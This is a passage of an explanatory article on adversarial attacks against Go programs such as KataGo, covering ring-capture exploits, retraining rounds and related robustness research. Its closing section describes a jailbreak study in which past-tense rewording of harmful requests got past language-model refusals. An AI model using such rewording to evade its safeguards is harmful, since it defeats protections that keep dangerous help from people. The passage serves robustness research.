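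Judging by the attacker's training history, KataGo's network seems to have several weaknesses in judging liberties, and double counting around a ring can explain only some of them. About 220 million steps into training, the attacker was beating KataGo's strongest network, playing without search, by capturing large groups that were usually not rings. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time, and KataGo failed to detect that its large group was about to run out of liberties. That strategy almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. The attacker switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps, and it beat high-search opponents consistently only towards the end of its 545 million steps.

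### Positions one stone apart

The evidence for local sensitivity comes from Wu's edits to board positions. Across many positions, he found that KataGo's misjudgement disappears if the surrounding stones no longer form a connected ring, even when the inner group remains surrounded.

Wang and colleagues made the comparison more exact with three pairs of positions. The first pair uses an artificial board, the second comes from a game that a human won against KataGo, and the third is based on one of the attacker's games. Within each pair, they broke or opened the ring by swapping the colours of one or two stones or moving one stone one space. They chose edits that did not change the best move, the leader or the fate of any group. In the pair from the human's game, the edit changes the score by at most one point. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

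The team then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards of each pair. The activity was similar in the early layers. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of the board that records one kind of information) differed across the entire board. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the third, where the ring was in fact safe. As a control, the researchers changed only the most recent move in a position whose ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had since trained on ring positions.

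These channels seem to respond to whether the ring is complete. But the researchers only observed them and didn't alter them to see whether the evaluation would change. They also warn that the root cause may lie in an earlier layer, since retraining had already changed the network's activity substantially by about layer 21.

### What the one-stone contrast proves

The contrast is a clear case of local sensitivity by definition, because the change is tiny and the right answer stays the same, but the evaluation goes from right to wrong. The contrast also avoids the main weakness of Lan and colleagues' experiment, in which adding pointless stones to Go boards changed the move history too. At least in the third pair, the researchers made sure the edited stone wasn't the latest move.

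The failing positions fill a large region rather than being isolated, since a ring of 20 stones on a 19 by 19 board leaves 341 other points where an edit might keep the ring intact. The contrast arises because this region has a sharp edge and the two positions in each pair lie on opposite sides of it. The toy agent whose second input $z$ was always 0 in training is a close parallel, if $z$ stands for the presence of a large ring. However, that agent's steep slope was left over from its random starting weights, whereas on Wu's account the jump comes from what the network learned, a rule that is correct for branching groups but gives a different answer as soon as the branches join up.

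The attacker brings about a ring and then plays for dozens of moves inside the region where KataGo's evaluation is wrong. It doesn't need the edge of that region either, because it doesn't win by adding one irrelevant stone to a position that KataGo understands. Making the network smoother might not help, because that could extend its mistake about complete rings to broken ones just as easily as it could extend its good judgement about broken rings to complete ones.

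Inside the region, the fault looks more like excessive invariance. At move 189 in the game described above, one stone determined whether Black could save the ring, yet KataGo's evaluation barely changed. As the attacker fills the ring's liberties, the danger grows with every stone, but KataGo's confidence stays above 99%. So the network reacts too strongly to whether the stones form a ring and too weakly to how close the ring is to capture.

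The coverage gap seems to be the more basic cause. It can explain why training left a faulty rule in place, and that rule would produce both the sharp edge and the insensitivity within it. Local input sensitivity is harder to defend as the more basic cause, because general instability on familiar positions wouldn't explain why the failures involve rings.

### Other programs and human attackers

If the attack depended on quirks of one set of weights, it should fail against other programs. Wang and colleagues tested the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and this attacker loses to novices. It was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

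Wu's checks suggest that the low rates understate the problem. He entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. The programs may differ more in how readily their style of play leads them to form rings than in how they judge them.

Playing style also matters between versions of KataGo. An attacker that beat the latest network did poorly against a very early one. The team's expert doubts that the early network judged the positions better. The early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

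People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine learned it by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He even beat a KataGo program after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before the first move. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

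A person can't calculate a precise pattern of stones to upset a particular network, so Pelrine followed a general plan. He set up an inner group, let the program surround it, surrounded the program's stones in turn, and secured the capture before the program reacted. The success of such a loose plan is strong evidence that the program fails in a wide range of positions.

### Is the type of network to blame?

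All the programs discussed so far use convolutional networks, so the relay of information from neighbour to neighbour might itself be the cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in a single layer, so information about one side of a ring doesn't have to travel around it stone by stone.

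The new program learned entirely from self-play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits and becomes superhuman at 65,536. *Vision transformer*, a web page about the experiment, describes three games against professionals. The program beat one professional and lost to another, who exploited a complicated opening that has troubled other Go programs. It won a rematch against the second professional after he agreed to avoid that opening.

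The original attacker beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness. As a control, they trained a convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. It was also highly vulnerable to the attacker trained against the transformer, which means the attacker wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers. In both networks the weakness appeared early and grew as the program became stronger.

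A transformer with only 16 layers may be too shallow to follow a long ring, so Tseng and colleagues built a much shorter one on an 11 by 11 board. The program misjudged that too. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The result refutes the claim that only convolutional networks have this fault. It is weaker evidence against the rest of Wu's account, which also attributes the fault to scarce data. A transformer can learn a rule that works only for branching groups if its training games contain almost nothing else.

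### Self-play or scarce data?

Convolution appears to have been ruled out, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program could learn a way of judging groups that is never tested in games against its own copies.

An experiment without self-play counts against this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers took 24 openings from games between KataGo and the attacker, each with a ring already on the board, and had each network play the attacker 30 times from each opening. The attacker won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid.

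The convolutional network had the weakness even though it had never played against itself, so self-play isn't necessary to produce the weakness. But the games started with the ring already in place, so they didn't test how often an attacker could lead these networks into forming one. The networks were also small and much weaker than KataGo, so they may have lost these positions simply because they play less well in general.

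The difference between the two networks shows that architecture still matters. Both trained on the same games and so had the same gap in coverage, but the hybrid handled the rings much better. Ju and colleagues also tested how well each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network, which often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence, and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so the hybrid was no better than that on average, though its results ranged from almost perfect to badly wrong.

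The table brings the tests together. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attackers and conditions differ.

| Program | Network | Learned from | Test | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Convolutional | Self-play | Attacker trained against it, 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | Convolutional | Self-play | KataGo's attacker, up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | Convolutional | Self-play | KataGo's attacker, 80,000 visits | 3.5% |
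| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | KataGo's attacker, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | Attacker trained further against it, 65,536 visits | 78% |
| Ju and colleagues' first network | Convolutional | Human games | KataGo's attacker, ring already on the board | 70.4% |
| Ju and colleagues' second network | Hybrid | Human games | KataGo's attacker, ring already on the board | 23.9% |

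Scarce data is the only one of the three possible causes that could apply to every row, since rings are rare in both human games and self-play. This is an argument by elimination, and it relies on Wu's estimate because none of these studies counted the rings in its training games. The programs are also all neural networks trained by small adjustments to their weights, which could also matter. The most plausible combination is that scarce data leaves the rule for rings undetermined, while the architecture influences which wrong rule the network learns and how confidently it applies that rule. Self-play may make rings even rarer, because two players with the same blind spot have no reason to fight over them.

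### Why search helps only partly

Until the search reaches the capture, each new position contains the ring, and the network evaluates the ring as safe. Lines in which KataGo doesn't defend the ring therefore get very high ratings, so the search tends to spend few visits on moves that would rescue it.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks on Go programs, the writer gwern suggested that some of these attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves away for the program to find. Wu replied that one of them was still an attack on a ring. The two ideas are compatible, because double counting would explain why the network makes the error and the delay would explain why the search doesn't correct it.

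Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs to avoid losing to the attack. Their expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each showing its last chance to win, and the researchers had KataGo search them again with more visits. They used fixed positions because, in full games, a program that searches more might do better only by forming fewer rings.

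| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly helps, but these positions came from an older attacker that had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. The final attacker trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and sets deeper traps. In a sample of the older attacker's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In a sample of the final attacker's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. If each turn offers five moves worth examining, two more turns multiply the number of sequences to examine by 25.

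Some of KataGo's wins also resulted more from the attacker's mistakes than from KataGo's judgement. In four of the ten KataGo wins the expert examined, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn. It sometimes waited because its search modelled KataGo as playing without look-ahead and failing to defend.

Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for a single move, at the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

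## What happens when the missing states are added to training?

Even a billion visits of search may not be enough for KataGo to recover once it has misjudged a large ring, so a repair has to change the network. If the network misjudges rings because its training games contained so few of them, adding rings to those games should correct the error. This is the strongest test of the coverage explanation because it changes the suspected cause and leaves most other things unchanged. Counting rare positions or comparing programs can only show that training gaps and failures occur together.

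A retrained program may stop losing to an attacker without having learned to judge rings. It may have learned to recognise that attacker's peculiar openings, or to play in a style that forms fewer rings. The extra games may also have made it less sensitive to irrelevant details. A frozen attacker can't adapt to the repaired program, so a fair test needs new attackers trained after the repair.

A new attacker can succeed under either explanation, so its success doesn't settle the cause. Suppose the toy agent wrongly answered yes at $x = 12$ because of a coverage gap. If its developers add correct examples between 11 and 13, it may still fail at 30. If the fault is instead a mislabelled example at $x = 5$, they can correct the label, but an attacker can move to another mislabelled example at 7. A repair should fix a whole stretch of inputs if the cause is a coverage gap, but only one narrow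 dip if the cause is local sensitivity.

### Starting KataGo's games from rings

In December 2022, KataGo's public training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attacker's strategy. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions and the project added them. KataGo played both sides of these games and learned from how they ended which groups would survive, so nobody had to tell it.

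It's hard to say how much experience this added. If endangered rings already came up in close to 0.1% of games, Wu's upper limit, the first batch less than doubled the number of these positions KataGo trained on. If the true share was far lower, the batch increased that number many times over.

After the missing states were added, KataGo needed several hundred million more training steps before the original attacker's win rate fell sharply. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, a new network beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 games at 32 visits. The attacker had won all 1,048 games against the network it was designed to beat, which also played without search.

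Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the May 2023 network, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued the attacks against two later networks.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any training on attack positions | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
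| December 2023 | Retrained against networks from August to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The attacker that beat the December 2023 network | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, and the May 2023 network had a different design from the later two, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean KataGo was getting worse at judging rings.

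In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the ring attacker that had beaten the December network, and from the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. The ring attacker's win rate fell much faster than the original attacker's had. KataGo may have been building on what it had already learned about rings, or the new attack may have been easier to learn because the attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier retraining had left fewer ways to attack and so forced this attacker into a narrower strategy.

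All this fits the coverage explanation well. KataGo improved where it gained experience, and the remaining attacks had to use positions that its new experience didn't include. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network built larger, more oblong rings than the originals. It also beat older KataGo networks that it had never trained against, and won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. So it probably exploited a weakness that the retraining had missed, rather than one that the retraining had created.

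Finding that weakness took little computation, however. Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is the work that one graphics processor of a particular type does in a day. They estimate that training the May 2024 network took about 41,500 GPU-days. The attacker was still improving when they stopped.

They also set a standard that doesn't depend on any attacker's budget. An agent is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over during a game and reliably do much better. None of the retrained networks meets this standard. In the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, a person could capture the attacker's inner group before the attacker captures the ring.

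### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", since nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position.

KataGo's training run has continued, and its training site records more than 93 million self-play games and lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026. The site's strength ratings are weak evidence of how well the networks handle rings, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which play similarly and don't target each other's weaknesses.

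KataGo has also released networks that use transformers, the design used in chatbots. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games with KataGo, says the new design misreads complicated fights less often, which may well include some fights around rings. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to ring attacks, so the change of design alone doesn't show that the weakness has gone. Wu's assessment doesn't show this either, because a network can judge nearly all the old positions correctly and still lose to an attacker that looks for new ones.

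### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers gave rings only a small share of its training because they wanted to keep the program as strong as possible. Tseng and colleagues trained against them much more heavily. They began with the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They repeated this nine times.

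During the defence phases, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It learned only from its own moves in the games against the attacker, so those games supplied about 10% of its examples of how to choose a move. Each new version's training data still included the games against all the earlier attackers.

In each round, KataGo learned to defend well against the attacker it had just faced. At 256 visits, it was soon winning more than 95% of these games, though it rarely reached 100%, which is odd against an opponent that plays so badly. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, but the next attacker usually learned to beat it.

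All nine attackers used rings, and they differed mostly in what they put inside. The first built a small living group there and the second a very large one. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed territory and let KataGo invade it, so KataGo's invading stones formed the ring. The seventh and eighth used kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth used a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle for a person and say that anyone who knows how to beat one attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn the defenses more or less separately.

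After the ninth defence phase, the final attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker took 26% as much computation as training the program it beat.

### Attackers that skipped the arms race

The ninth attacker had learned from eight earlier rounds, which might have given it an unusual advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker against the final version of KataGo, without access to the intermediate versions. It started from an early form of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings, but it still learned to use them.

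This attack relies on the bamboo joint, a standard way of connecting stones. Two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other and the pairs stay connected. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring that includes several of these joints, then surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, but this fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring on its next turn. KataGo could instead have captured one of the many attacking stones that were also about to run out of liberties.

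This looks like excessive invariance. Connecting the joint is correct in thousands of ordinary games, and KataGo still connects when a shortage of liberties makes the move disastrous.

The fresh attacker, trained with only 5% as much computation as its victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another attacker, which started from the finished version of the original and tended to open by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

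Despite those low figures, heavy search does not make the retrained KataGo safe, since the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness because an attacker's success depends heavily on where it starts and which strategy it happens to find first. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight made little progress against the versions of KataGo they trained on, but the ninth attacker later beat those versions too, even at high visits.

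The retraining also made the network weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network beat the final retrained version in 66% of games. Ordinary self-play could perhaps have restored the lost strength, but the result shows why KataGo's developers didn't devote a fifth of their games to attackers.

### Too many kinds of ring, or no concept of a ring?

Wu says in the interview that there are too many cases for the training data to cover. Ring fights differ in how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, whether there is a ko, and whether two, three or four groups are involved. If rings varied in ten ways with three options each, for example, there would be 59,049 combinations. The KataGo site recorded about 314,000 new training games in one week of 2026. If 0.3% of them started from rings, it would take more than a year to cover every combination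 once.

Some rules of thumb that work elsewhere also fail for rings. Players usually call an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the stones around it can then be cut apart and the eye will eventually disappear. A group with only false eyes normally dies. In a ring, though, the stones around a false eye may still be connected through the rest of the ring, so two such eyes can keep the whole group alive. Go players call this a two-headed dragon. Beginners often misjudge it too, but learn it quickly once someone explains it.

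Tseng and colleagues attribute the failure more to what the network learns from its examples. They say that these programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs pick up easily, despite training on many examples in which that feature decides the game. On this view, KataGo never acquires a general concept of a ring that it could apply to new cases, so more examples would only teach it more individual rings.

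The two accounts overlap a good deal. Wu also says that networks, unlike people, seem to need examples of nearly every variation. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

Each retrained KataGo learned to handle the kind of ring it had practised against. Wang and colleagues had also found channels in KataGo's network whose activity changed when a ring was broken, so the network seems to represent the shape in some way. It is therefore hard to argue that KataGo can't represent rings at all. More plausibly, what it learns about one kind of ring doesn't carry over to others.

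It's also unclear whether the examples were numerous. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's public run used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to ring positions, they received about 55 GPU-days. The nine defence phases took 282 GPU-days, and 18% of that is about 51. The comparison is crude because the two programs used different networks and amounts of search, but it suggests that the nine-round experiment concentrated the practice without providing vastly more of it.

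The dispute also depends on what counts as a kind of state. If all positions with large rings count as one kind, the nine-round experiment filled the coverage gap, and the remaining failures need another explanation. If every combination of liberties, eyes and kos is a separate kind, the gap is still enormous. Researchers therefore have to define the kinds before the attack begins.

An experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would sort ring positions into kinds by features a person can check, then train two networks on only some of the kinds. One network would get the normal inputs, and the other would also get an input marking every stone that belongs to a ring. Researchers would then test both networks on the omitted kinds and against attackers trained to exploit them.

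If the marked input largely removed the failures, that would support Tseng and colleagues, because the same data would have been enough for a network that recognised rings. If both networks kept failing on the omitted kinds but learned them once they got examples, Wu's account would look better, because recognising the ring would not be enough to judge the fight around it. The experiment should also vary the number of kinds in training. If results on the omitted kinds improved steadily as that number grew, that would show that variety can eventually teach a general rule.

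The experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether adding the missing states to training makes the network harder to attack. After training on many rings, the network was still weak at low search. The bamboo-joint attacker was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unprotected network. At high visits, the retrained network was much harder to attack.

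### Retraining the robots

Gleave and colleagues had found a similar problem with the runner that fell over when an attacker lay on the ground. They trained one copy of the runner further against this attacker alone, and another copy on a random mix of games against the attacker and a normal blocker. Both learned to beat the attacker, whose win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%.

The copy that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. The other copy did better, but the normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, compared with just under half before retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on signals that are useful against normal opponents but easy for an attacker to manipulate. Relying less on those signals would make the runner worse against normal opponents, a trade-off the blindfolded runner had also shown.

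They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they did it by lying flat and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had never touched its opponent.

This result supports the coverage explanation more than the win rates suggest. The retraining seems to have stopped strange poses from disrupting the runner, and the next attackers had to use physical contact. In Go, by contrast, the new attackers kept using rings. The new robot attackers also beat the original runner, so tripping it was probably possible before the retraining. Gleave and colleagues don't report a blindfold test for the new attackers, which would show how much of their success still depends on what the runner sees.

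### Practising against a population

If each round of retraining closes only one gap, an agent might do better facing many different opponents from the start. Gleave and colleagues proposed a version of this in which developers keep adding new agents to a pool. Each agent trains for a long time against a fixed opponent before moving on, to keep both sides from settling into a shared routine.

Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victims met too few kinds of attacker. In 2022 they tested population training, in which victims train against a diverse set of opponents, in two simple games with few input dimensions. They measured how long a new attacker needed to train before it could exploit the victims. Population training increased this time, and larger populations increased it more.

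The victims became harder for opponents outside the population to exploit, which supports the coverage explanation. This result doesn't show that enough variety would make them impossible to exploit. Training with a bigger population also exposes an agent to more varied behaviour in general, which could make its reactions less extreme. In this study, that effect is hard to separate from better coverage of particular states.

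For Go, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the opponents. In the nine-round experiment, the attack phases used about 5,100 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the defence phases. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest methods that build a population of strategies by repeatedly adding a strong reply to the existing ones. Such methods might discover ring attacks without anyone pointing them out, but Tseng and colleagues did not test the methods.

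### Choosing where self-play begins

An alternative that takes less compute is to keep self-play but change where the games begin. KataGo did this with ring positions, but people had to find those positions first. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, automated the choice of starting positions with a method called Go-Exploit, which starts new self-play games from positions sampled from an archive of earlier play and search.

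Standard AlphaZero begins every game from the opening position and deliberately varies its moves only in the first few turns, so it explores a fairly narrow range of late positions. Go-Exploit reaches more of them. Its games are also shorter, so the same amount of play produces more separate results to learn from. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, it needed fewer examples to learn than standard AlphaZero and became a stronger player.

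Go-Exploit treats all the positions in its archive alike. A successor from 2026, regret-guided search control, favours positions where the agent's evaluation differed most from the eventual result, so the agent practises where it has made its worst mistakes. This seems well suited to rings, because KataGo stays very confident until it loses a ring, so a single such game would produce a huge discrepancy.

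That first game is hard to get because both methods collect positions from the agent's own play and search. If both copies of a program fail to detect the danger to a ring, the ring may survive. The result would then agree with the faulty evaluation, leaving the method no error to correct. Regret-guided starts should therefore work best on mistakes that self-play occasionally exposes, and poorly on those it never exposes. Adding even a few games against a trained attacker could produce results that contradict the evaluation.

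Researchers tested both methods mainly for playing strength, which is a poor measure of exploitability. The methods could still help with failures in ordinary play, such as the Chomp agents' mistakes on the opening move. Starting some games near the end, where the right moves are easier to learn, might have given the agents reliable results from which to learn earlier moves. If so, the repair would have worked by improving the learning signal, since the opening was always part of training.

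### Refusals and the past tense

A similar retraining result comes from language models. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the requests used in that training correspond to the states an agent has visited. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that many models refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but answer when asked how people used to make one.

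OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of a standard set of harmful requests when they were made directly. When another language model rewrote the requests in the past tense, with up to 20 attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeded for 88% of them. If the attempts on each request are independent, at least one attempt in ten must have worked on average. Failures were therefore common across past-tense wordings and could be found without a careful search for an exact phrase, as a coverage gap predicts.

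When Andriushchenko and Flammarion further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of harmful requests phrased in the past tense, it learned to refuse them. The model could evidently recognise the harm in such requests once its training data included these refusals.

But missing data may not be the whole explanation. Requests about the future worked less well as an attack, although refusal training presumably contained few of those too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more harmless than hypothetical questions about the future. They could have learned this from plentiful data, since most questions about the past are harmless. The past tense would then trigger a familiar association where it doesn't apply, much as the threat to a bamboo joint triggers KataGo's usual reply.

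The repair also doesn't show what the model learned. It might have learned that the tense of a request doesn't change the harm, or only that past-tense questions about weapons call for a refusal. Testing the model on harmless historical questions would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a model that had learned the cruder rule would start refusing some of them. It would also help to test new rewordings that keep the harmful content but change something other than the tense.
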